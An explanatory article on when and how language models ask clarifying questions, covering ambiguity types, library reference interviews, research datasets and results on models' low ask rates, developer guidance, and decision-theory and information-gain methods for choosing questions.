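# Getting language models to ask clarifying questions: prompting, Socratic self-questioning and failures to ask

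## What clarifying questions are and what they are for

A clarifying question is a question to a user about what a request means or what it leaves out. Librarians and doctors routinely ask such questions. Chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can ask them too, but rarely do unless someone tells them to. They usually pick a likely meaning and respond to that. A developer can change this with a written instruction or further training. The aim is for the model to ask only when the user's reply would change what it does next, since any other question just wastes the user's time.

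Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example from company accounts. A user shows a model a table of a company's deferred tax assets, with figures for 2019 and 2018, and asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (An operating loss carryforward is a past loss that a company may set against later profits to lower its tax.) The user means the amount as of December 31, 2019, which is 73,260, but hasn't specified the date.

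The model can guess without telling the user. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a standard model combines the two years into a single incorrect number, which is worse than picking the wrong year. Such a reply doesn't show the user that there was a choice to make.

A model can also answer and state its assumption, for instance by giving 73,260 as the 2019 figure and adding that the table also lists 2018. A user who meant 2019 then has the answer, and one who meant 2018 knows what to correct, though Li and colleagues did not test this kind of reply. It works less well when the model would be writing a forty-page report or making an irreversible bank transfer based on the assumption.

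The model can also ask the user, and then much depends on the question. One model, working from a prompt alone, asked whether the user could provide more context. The user replied, "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward", and the model answered 131,028, a wrong total. A version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 that Li and colleagues had trained to ask questions asked "Which period are you asking about?", learned the date and answered 73,260. The test somewhat favored the specific question, because the user was a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user in a test and knows the intended task. Li and colleagues had instructed theirs, GPT-4o, to push back on vague questions and not to volunteer details. A person might have said "the 2019 one" straight away. Even so, the vague question relied on a user who didn't know anything was missing to work out what to add.

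### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is *ambiguous* when it can be read in more than one way, and *underspecified* when it lacks information needed to carry it out. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which is ambiguous because the user may want a literal translation or the name of the flower that symbolizes the dead. "Write a speech for my sister's wedding" is underspecified because its meaning is clear, but writing a good speech requires knowing something about the sister.

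In practice the two overlap, because a missing detail often produces several readings. "Who was the president in 1989?" doesn't name a country, so *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) counts it as ambiguous and adds "in Russia" to make it clear. In *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov (2023) treat an underspecified question as one with several answers, each correct under a different interpretation. The question about the tax table is another example of this overlap.

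Su and Cardie sort unclear factual questions by what is unclear about them. The examples below are theirs, and the last column adds a clarifying question that would resolve each one.

| Type | Example | Why it is unclear | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | "Who was the president?" | No year | Which year? |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several characters share the name | From which series or film? |
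| Version | "Who played Annie?" | There are 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions | Which version? |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle would all fit | How detailed an answer? |
| Semantic | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | Translation or symbol | The phrase, or the flower itself? |
| Locale | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | US and UK dates differ | In which country? |

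Giving models more text to read does not reliably close gaps like these. Su and Cardie put factual questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that the models struggle with the ambiguous questions because they don't know what the asker meant, which no passage can supply. They did not test that explanation directly, but it fits the tax table, where the model had every figure it needed.

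### Clarifying, probing and baseline questions

Some useful questions to a user are about something other than the wording of the request. A *probing question* draws out needs, reasons or beliefs that the user has not stated. A *baseline question* establishes the user's starting point, such as what they already know, their symptoms or what they have tried, before the model gives advice.

Taylor's 1968 study, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, has good examples of all of these. Taylor recorded long interviews with librarians who served specialists such as engineers and chemists. One librarian recalled a man who requested information about "contact terminals". The librarian asked two clarifying questions, first whether he meant the spring terminals in plugs and jacks, then whether he meant soldered ones, and learned that he wanted the wrapped type. Most of the librarians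 also thought it essential to probe by asking what the information was for. One inquiry about whether a certain place existed had turned into a search for material on rat repellents. Before sending anyone to an expert, one librarian asked a baseline question, "Whom have you talked to?", to avoid repeating work already done.

Asking people why they need something may clarify both their purpose and what they mean. Taylor observed that people often cannot define what they want but can explain why they need it.

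### Two meanings of Socratic prompting

*Socratic prompting* means instructing a model to work by asking questions, and is named after Socrates, who taught largely that way. The model may put its questions to the user, or it may write and answer them itself before responding, which is called *self-questioning*. Li and colleagues separate the two by giving their model distinct actions: THINK for private reasoning, CLARIFY for a question to the user, and ANSWER to finish.

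Self-questioning can help a model use information it already has, such as a detail it passed over earlier in the conversation. With the tax table, the model could notice that the table covers two years and that the user named neither, and it might reason that people usually want the latest figures. It could not find out which year this user had in mind, because only the user knows that. But self-questioning may lead the model to recognize that it needs to ask.

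### How developers steer a model, and how they count its questions

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. A chat model is further trained to reply to messages. The quickest way to change its behaviour is through the *system prompt*, text that the developer places before the conversation and users usually do not see. Li and colleagues' system prompt includes the line "First THINK, then CLARIFY if ambiguous, then ANSWER."

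Training changes the model itself. In *training on human preferences*, people compare or rate replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. Su and Cardie suspect that this encourages models to guess without saying so, because raters favour replies that look helpful and may give little credit for admitting that a question is unclear. Their experiments compared finished models and did not vary the training, so this is still a conjecture. *Reinforcement learning* is a broader method in which the model tries something, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The reward can come from human ratings or from a fixed rule. Li and colleagues use a rule that adds points when the model asks about an ambiguous question and subtracts points when it asks about a clear one.

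Guessing is riskier when the model is an *agent*, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent that misreads a request at the first step may base every later step on that mistake.

To compare models, researchers need to count the questions models ask in response to clear requests as well as unclear ones. The *ask rate* is the share of requests on which a model asks the user something. *Selectivity* is the ask rate on unclear requests minus the ask rate on clear ones, so it is zero for a model that always asks or never asks. *Over-asking* means asking when the answer would not change what the model should do.

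*Information gain* is how much the reply to a question reduces uncertainty over the possible meanings of a request, measured in bits. If 2018 and 2019 are equally likely, a reply that names the year provides one bit, and a reply that repeats the request provides none. The *value of information* is how much better the expected result is with the reply than without it. If the model reads the table correctly, it will be right half the time by guessing the year and every time with the reply. If both years had the same figure, the reply would still provide one bit, but it would have no value because the answer would be the same either way.

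### From the reference desk to the prompt

Librarians studied the problem long before computers could answer questions. In 1876 Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts, read a paper to the first conference of the American Library Association urging librarians to talk with their readers. *History and Functions of Reference Service* counts it as the first professional discussion of what librarians now call reference service. Goldin (2026) recounts in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* that Green noticed scholars asked confidently for what they wanted, while schoolchildren and humbler readers needed encouragement to ask at all. Not all librarians agreed with Green. According to College & Research Libraries News' *Reference service*, some did not care to answer frivolous questions, and others thought their time was better spent on catalogues and book lists.

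The conversation that Green recommended grew into the *reference interview*, in which a librarian questions a reader before searching. Taylor's account of why it is necessary still applies well to chat interfaces. A need begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to express. It becomes a rambling mental description, then a clear statement, and finally a "compromised" question, recast to suit what the person expects the library's files to provide. The librarian hears only this last version and has to work back to the original need. In 1986 Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published a method for this called neutral questioning, in which the librarian asks about the person's situation and plans instead of guessing at the topic. Goldin reports that in Dewdney's field research, librarians trained in the method gave more helpful answers.

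Search engine researchers faced the same problem, but with queries of a few words and no librarian. Early studies used data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but *ConvAI3* (2020) notes that these data covered only narrow topics. Aliannejadi and colleagues released a broader dataset, Qulac, with *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019). It started from about 200 search topics, each either ambiguous or "faceted", meaning that it had several sides a user might care about. *Guided Transformer* (2020) puts the average at just under four facets per topic. Crowd workers wrote clarifying questions for each topic, and in a second round workers answered them as someone interested in one particular facet would, producing more than 10,000 question-answer pairs. In the Qulac experiments, asking one good question raised the share of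 searches with a relevant first result to more than two and a half times its earlier level. That figure is an upper limit because it comes from an "oracle", an idealised system that selects the best question.

Most of Qulac's topics were unclear, so it could be used to test which question a system should ask, but it was little use for testing whether to ask one. ClariQ, the dataset for the 2020 ConvAI3 challenge, extended Qulac with topics that needed no clarification. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) describes an early user simulator built with both datasets. Given a query and the intent behind it, the simulator answers any clarifying question a search system asks.

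Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, examined 14,042 full questions that people had typed into Google and found that more than half had several defensible answers. Many of the ambiguities are easy to miss. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" seems to have one answer, but the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues wanted their system to reply immediately with every reading and its answer rather than ask clarifying questions, which they saw as prolonging the search. For the film this is surely right, since two dates fit in one sentence, but a list becomes unwieldy as the readings multiply. The dataset *ASQA* (2022), in which each question must be answered with a single paragraph covering all the readings, started from 7,207 of these ambiguous questions, some with as many as 46 readings, and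 had to drop the 417 that had more than six.

The first prompts that let a general-purpose language model choose between answering and asking appeared at the end of 2022. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, took 200 trivia questions and made an unclear twin of each, usually by removing a name, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Their method runs in stages:

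1. The model sees a few sample questions marked as ambiguous or not, followed by the new question. The probability it gives to the word "True" after "This question is ambiguous:" serves as a score.
2. If the score indicates a clear question, the model answers it.
3. Otherwise a second prompt adds a line saying that the bot must first ask a clarifying question, and the model completes it.
4. A second language model, which has seen the original question, replies as the user would, and the first model then answers.

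Kuhn and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1, or as 0.8 if the model had asked about a question that was already clear. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the default prompt scored 34% on the mixed set. Telling the model to ask when a question was ambiguous raised this only to 37.5%, because it still seldom asked. Asking every time scored 48%, and the staged method scored 54%. Without the penalty for needless questions, asking every time scored within about a point of the staged method, so the first stage mostly reduced needless questions and added hardly any correct answers.

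The result also showed that a model could recognise an unclear question and still not ask about it. Kuhn and colleagues guessed that its training data contained few conversations with clarifying questions. But a "she" with no name attached is a much easier ambiguity to spot than a film's two release dates. In the same year, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on conversations built from the AmbigQA questions, and it improved only slightly. Of the requests it treated as clear, 44.5% were ambiguous.

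## Checking what a model does when nobody tells it to ask

A developer can measure how often a model asks questions on its own by giving it clear and unclear requests, with no instruction about asking questions, and counting the replies that contain a question. To interpret the count, the developer needs some idea of how often the model should ask. OpenAI has published fairly detailed guidance on this.

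### What developers want

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question (OpenAI, 2025). The model should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task anyway and mention what information would help. It should hold off only when the request is too unclear to attempt or a mistake would be too serious.

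In OpenAI's examples, a user who wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband should get questions about tone and shared memories, because a generic card is of little use. A user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester should get a list for Rochester, New York, and an offer to help if they meant a different Rochester. "Who's on the roster of the giants?" could refer to a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo, so the model should ask which one or cover them all, unless it remembers that the user follows one of them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model should guess about Rochester but not about the Giants. Presumably one Rochester is the likelier meaning, while none of the three teams stands out.

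The guidance is different when a program will read the output. If a developer asks the model to translate Python code and return only valid JavaScript, the model should not ask where the code will run, since a question in place of code could break the developer's software. All of this guidance is a default that the context of a conversation can override.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The advice on unclear requests changed less than the structure. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. It reports that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings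 if it can and seek clarification as needed. The model should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, highlights a rule for agents and for models that remember earlier conversations. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details.

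Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", which leaves when to ask largely up to Claude's judgement.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that the Model Spec usually aims up to three months ahead of what current models do, and that training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well models follow the document, using 596 prompts that covered 225 of its points, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for clarifying questions, and with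 fewer than three prompts per point, such a figure would be very rough, so measuring how often models ask requires a test built for that purpose.

### Recognising an unclear question and asking about it

Su and Cardie published the most direct test so far in May 2026. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, the collection of real Google queries described earlier. Annotators had marked 425 of these questions as clear and 575 as ambiguous. Ten models simply responded to the questions in one setting and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another. Su and Cardie then had another model, GPT-5 nano, label each reply from the first setting as answering, refusing or asking a clarifying question, or as some combination of these.

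The table gives the results, in percentages, without the retrieved Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ask rate, ambiguous questions | Ask rate, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
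| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

These models date from 2023 to 2025. The exact Claude versions are uncertain, because Su and Cardie name Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku in their text but list identifiers for the 4.5 versions in an appendix table.

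Eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but the models rarely asked about them when answering, a pattern Su and Cardie call "knowing but not showing". GPT-4o recognised the most but asked about three of the 575 questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, about 28.

However, the models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the first column suggests. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, so if it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about those needlessly. When it called a question ambiguous, it was right about 64% of the time, which is not much better than chance because 57.5% of all the questions were ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B barely told the two kinds apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, each calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more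 often than clear ones.

Some of these false alarms may be reasonable. Annotators can overlook a second reading, and Su and Cardie's judging prompt defines a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, which is true of many short questions. But GPT-4.1 also labeled as ambiguous 52% of the questions that the annotators had rewritten to have a single meaning.

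The models also differed from people in the kinds of ambiguity they identified. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 to sort the explanations that models gave when they correctly identified a question as ambiguous. Almost all the models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to scope much less often. A model may therefore recognize that there are several Ben Stones but miss that "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent or a single battle.

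Two details of the method make the ask rates less certain. Su and Cardie say they told the model to answer "directly" in the answering setting, and wording like that could discourage questions. GPT-5 nano's labels also contradict one another. By its count, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked about 0.3%, so at least 99% of its replies should have been labelled only as answers. GPT-5 nano gave just 91.7% of them that label. That seven-point gap is larger than any ask rate in the table. The models probably did seldom ask, but differences of a point or less between their ask rates are unreliable.

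### Missing pictures and missing details

Models also tend not to ask when the missing information is visual. De Min and colleagues built ProactiveBench, a test for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports results for 22 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-VL. In each task, something prevents the model from identifying the object, such as a block in front of it, a noisy image, a rough sketch or a bad camera angle. The model can guess, give up, or ask for help by suggesting a remedy, such as moving the block. The researchers removed any task that a model could solve at first sight, so success required asking for help.

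The models identified 79.8% of objects on average when the objects were in plain view, but only 17.5% on ProactiveBench. In the tasks with objects hidden behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the models asked for help, and a model can ask and still misidentify the object. Removing the easy tasks also makes the drop look steeper. But the models could clearly recognise the objects once they saw them, so most of the difficulty lay in getting to see them.

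Bigger or newer models did not generally score higher. InternVL3-1B scored 27.1%, while the larger InternVL3-8B scored 12.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8%, while the newer and much larger LLaVA-OV-72B scored 13%.

Some models seemed more likely to ask than others, so the researchers replaced the sensible suggestions with useless ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch. The models chose these just as readily. LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model chose a suggestion 37% of the time when the suggestions were sensible and 49% when they were useless. A model like this might have a respectable ask rate without identifying what information it needs. Explicit hints in the prompt raised average accuracy to 25.8%, which was still no better than chance, and in 16% of cases the models kept making suggestions until they ran out of steps.

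*InfoQuest* (2025) gave models vague, open-ended text requests from simulated people whose circumstances the models had to find out. Commercial models generally did better than open ones, but all of them struggled to collect the important facts and often gave long, generic answers instead.

A wrong guess can also affect the rest of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per message. Across six kinds of task and 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance fell by 39% compared with receiving everything at once. The models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instructions, so the rewording was not the main cause. They tended to fill in missing details themselves, attempt a full solution too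 early and then stick to it as the real details arrived. The experiment does not measure asking, because the simulated user supplied the next piece whether or not the model asked. But it suggests that relying on the user to correct a bad assumption is risky, because the model may not fully abandon it afterward.

### Why models answer instead of asking

The usual explanation for why chat models so rarely ask questions is Su and Cardie's untested conjecture that human raters reward guessing. Raters who see only one turn miss the benefit of a question, which comes only after the user replies. The best related evidence comes from De Min and colleagues, who retrained two small models by reinforcement learning on about 27,000 examples. When a correct answer earned more reward than a request for help, the models learned to ask when they were stuck, and scored 37.4% and 38.6% on ProactiveBench, ahead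 of all 22 models tested earlier. The Decoder reports that equal rewards led to constant requests for help, and accuracy fell to 5.4%. Rewards can therefore make a model ask too often or more sensibly, but these results don't show that human ratings caused today's chat models to ask so rarely. A better test would compare models trained on ordinary ratings with models trained on preference labels that take later turns into account.

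Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, may also encourage guessing. In Su and Cardie's answering setting, a reply counted as correct if it matched a reference answer. A model that only asked a sensible question would have scored zero, while GPT-4.1 answered almost all of the ambiguous questions and scored 53% on them. A developer who picks models by scores like these will end up with models that guess. This incentive is plausible, but none of these experiments shows how much it has affected training.

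The evidence about retrieved text is better. In Su and Cardie's experiments, adding the Wikipedia passages lowered the ask rate on ambiguous questions for eight of the ten models and raised it for none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer and don't use them to look for other readings of the question.

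Their own figures suggest that this is only part of what happened. With the passages, nine of the ten models got better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones, which they should not have done if the passages had merely made every question look answerable. On average, the models called ambiguous questions ambiguous about 12 points more often than clear ones without the passages, and about 21 points more often with them. Haiku had asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, but with the passages it asked on about 0.5% of the clear questions and 2.4% of the ambiguous ones. So the passages reduced both useful and useless requests for clarification, though most of the requests Haiku stopped making were useless ones.

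Another possible cause is the product's system prompt, since a company that wants quick results may tell its model not to stop and ask. In parts of its 2025 guidance, OpenAI similarly wants the model to favour immediately usable work over partial work and generally to comply with requests "without questioning them". But neither system prompts nor this guidance can explain much of what Su and Cardie found, because they seem to have tested the models without any product's prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older than the guidance.

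These explanations all concern how willing a model is to ask, but a model also has to recognise when a request is ambiguous. A reluctant model that recognised ambiguity well would ask rarely, but nearly always about the right things. Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked more often than most of the other models, but without passages they asked about clear questions more often than about unclear ones. ProactiveBench's useless suggestions showed the same weakness. Encouraging models like these to ask more would mostly add questions, without ensuring that they were the right ones.

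### Running the check on another model

The results above come from models several generations old. GPT-5.4 still tended to commit to an answer early, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asks more readily than its predecessors, and behaviour can change again with the next release. A developer can test how a particular model behaves with a few hundred requests.

1. **Write matched pairs.** Take real requests that lack something important, and make a clear twin of each by adding the missing detail. "Book me a table for Friday" might become "Book me a table for two at Rossi's at 7 pm on Friday". Matched pairs are better than unrelated clear and unclear requests, which may also differ in topic or difficulty.
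2. **Decide in advance what a good reply would do.** Some unclear requests deserve a question, like the one about the Giants. For others, like the one about Rochester, an answer with a stated assumption is better. Without this step, a model that asks about everything unclear will look better than it is.
3. **Send each request in a new conversation.** Do not tell the model to ask questions, and do not tell it to answer directly either. Use the product's normal system prompt, then repeat the test without it to see whether the prompt is suppressing questions. If the product retrieves documents, test with and without those too. Since the same model can reply differently to the same request, run each one several times.
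4. **Label the replies.** For each reply, record separately whether it gives an answer, asks a clarifying question, refuses or states an assumption. A reply may do several of these, and an answer followed by a question is very different from a question alone. Offers such as "Would you like more detail?" do not count as clarifying questions.
5. **Check the labels.** Su and Cardie's prompt for labelling replies is a good starting point if another model does the work. It asks the labelling model to decide whether a reply was "only answered", which is where the contradictions described above appeared. It is safer to work that out from the other labels with a line of code. A person should also read a sample of the replies, including every reply labelled as a question if there are only a few.

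Suppose that a model asks about 30 of 100 unclear requests and 10 of their 100 clear twins. Its ask rates are 30% and 10%, and its selectivity is 20 points. How far to trust that figure depends on the pairs in which the model asked about one request and not the other. If it asked about only the unclear request in 24 pairs and only the clear one in 4, the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, is

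$$\frac{\sqrt{24+4-\frac{(24-4)^2}{100}}}{100}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the true selectivity could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. A hundred pairs are enough to show that this model asks more often when it should, but too few to separate it from a model with a selectivity of 25. Repeated runs of the same request do not count as extra pairs here. The developer should average them first, because they reveal how consistent the model is but add no new situations. If the model never asks in 100 different unclear requests, its true ask rate on such requests could still be as high as about 3%.

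It also helps to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it would need more information to answer each request. If it reliably identifies the unclear request in each pair but doesn't ask about it, an instruction to ask may be enough. If it flags both requests, the same instruction will probably make it ask about both.

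## Deciding whether to ask and which question to ask

A model that recognises an unclear request still has to decide whether to interrupt the user with a question. A simple rule from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is to ask when the value of information outweighs the drawbacks of asking. These include the user's time, delay to the task and the chance that the user gets annoyed and leaves. A developer has to measure them on the same scale as the results, whether in money, minutes or made-up points.

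### What a question is worth

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A result that fits what the user meant scores 10 points, and any other result scores 0. A model that guesses the more likely reading scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, while a model that asks and learns the meaning scores 10. Asking therefore adds 3 points on average, and it is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

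Now suppose that a wrong result does 20 points of damage. Guessing is then worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, so the limit rises to 9, even though the request is just as clear as before.

Replies can also be unhelpful. If the reply settles the matter only 80% of the time, and otherwise leaves the model where it started, asking in the first case is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 points, and the limit falls from 3 to 2.4. In general, if *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, *R* the value of a right result, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *s* the chance that the reply settles the matter, then

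$$\text{value of information} = s\,(1-p)\,(R+L)$$

| Case | Guessing | Asking, before its cost | Most a question can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result worth 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong result costs 20 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong result worth 0, reply settles it 80% of the time | 7 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Wrong result costs 20, reply settles it 80% of the time | 1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |

The formula also gives the confidence a model needs to proceed without asking. If asking a question deducts 1 point and the reply always resolves the ambiguity, the model should ask whenever *p* is below 0.9 in the first case and below about 0.97 in the second.

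The formula compares asking only with guessing, but doing nothing is sometimes better than guessing. If *p* is 0.6 and a mistake loses 20 points, guessing is worth −2 points on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. The question is then worth 10 points, its advantage over doing nothing, and the formula overestimates its value at 12.

The more common alternative is to answer and state the assumption. A question inconveniences every user, but only the 30% whose meaning the model missed have to make a correction. If a question counts as 1 point of inconvenience, stating the assumption is better as long as a correction counts as less than about 3.3 points. A list of colleges for the wrong Rochester is easy to correct, but a payment to the wrong account is not. The calculation also depends on the user noticing the assumption.

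The model must also be able to use the reply. If it would answer correctly only 60% of the time even after learning the meaning, the first question is worth 1.8 points instead of 3. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this on GPT-3 and two Llama-2 chat models, all now very old. They gave each model an unclear input, then added a clarifying question and reply written by GPT-3.5, which had seen all the possible readings. On AmbigQA questions, the exchange raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally, and from 51.8% to 61.8% when they weighted the readings by what people had probably meant. The second gain is smaller because GPT-3 often guessed the usual meaning without the exchange.

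Even with the exchange, GPT-3 got more than a third of the answers wrong. When Llama-2 13B chose between French translations of ambiguous English sentences, the exchange lowered its accuracy from 50% to 41%. For that model and task, asking would have been a bad idea even if it took the user no effort.

### Information gain

When there are many possible meanings, a model also has to choose among questions. One way is to compare how much uncertainty each question would remove. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For meanings with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

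$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the reply minus the average entropy after it. Take eight equally likely meanings, which have an entropy of 3 bits, and two yes/no questions:

- **An even split.** Either reply leaves four meanings, with an entropy of 2 bits. The gain is 1 bit.
- **One against seven.** There is a 1 in 8 chance that the reply identifies the meaning and leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise seven meanings remain, with an entropy of about 2.81 bits. The average is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the gain is about 0.54.

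Three even splits always find the meaning. Checking the meanings one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and can take seven.

These figures assume that each meaning leads to a definite reply. Real replies are less tidy. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that a user who gets a yes/no question about one reading may simply reply "no", which leaves the other readings open, or may not know enough to be precise. A good measure should subtract any uncertainty in the reply that would remain even if the model already knew what the user meant:

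$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{reply}) - \text{average } H(\text{reply given the meaning})$$

This is equal to the first definition but often easier to calculate. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate it with the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies something by asking yes/no questions. The player already knows that the answer is a man born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Banksy. The figures are illustrative.

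| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty left if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The reply about heavy metal is almost as hard to predict as the one about Europe, but knowing that the man was Obama would not make it any easier to predict. A method that rates questions only by how unpredictable their replies are would rate the two about equally. The same mistake with a clarifying question would mean asking about something the user has no view on.

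A clarifying question can yield a full bit of information and still be useless if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. Suppose a user who belongs to two teams asks an assistant to book a room for "the team meeting", and the only free room is big enough for either team. The assistant will book that room whichever team the user means.

A question can also be worth asking when the reply provides little information. Suppose a user says "Send the draft to Sam", and the address book has two Sams. The user probably means a colleague (95%) but might mean a customer (5%). The reply provides only 0.29 bits, against 0.88 for the 0.7 and 0.3 readings above. But if the draft contains confidential prices and sending it to the wrong Sam would lose 200 points, the question is worth 0.05 × (10 + 200) = 10.5 points. Information gain is a good substitute for value only when different meanings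 require different actions and all mistakes are about equally bad.

### Estimating the probabilities

The examples gave the probabilities, but a real model has to estimate them. This is usually done by sampling, which means running the same request through the model several times with some randomness and counting how often each result occurs. If seven of ten runs produce one reading and three produce another, the estimate of *p* is 0.7.

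Ten runs is a small sample. With a 7 to 3 split, a 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 0.35 to 0.93, so a question that seems worth 3 points could be worth less than 1. The runs also measure how often the model would choose each reading, which may differ from how often users mean it. A company with records of what its users turned out to want should use those instead.

It also matters what the developer counts. Different answers may come from an unclear request or from a model that doesn't know the answer. If someone asks for the population of a small village in 1840, a model may give ten different figures, and no clarifying question will help. Zhang and Choi's method, IntentSim, tries to separate the two by counting possible user replies:

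1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It then plays the user and replies to that question ten times.
3. A second, smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups is the score. A high score suggests that the user could plausibly mean several different things.

In Zhang and Choi's illustration, the model responded to the sentence "There, on the trunk" by asking what type of trunk the user meant. Of the simulated replies, 60% described the back of a car and 40% a large case, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

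Zhang and Choi then let each method ask about only a fixed share of inputs and compared the improvement with that from asking about all of them. On factual questions with GPT-3, asking about the 30% that IntentSim ranked highest gave 49% of the full improvement, while choosing at random would have given about 30%. Sampling ten answers and measuring their entropy also gave 49%, so simulating the user added almost nothing on these questions.

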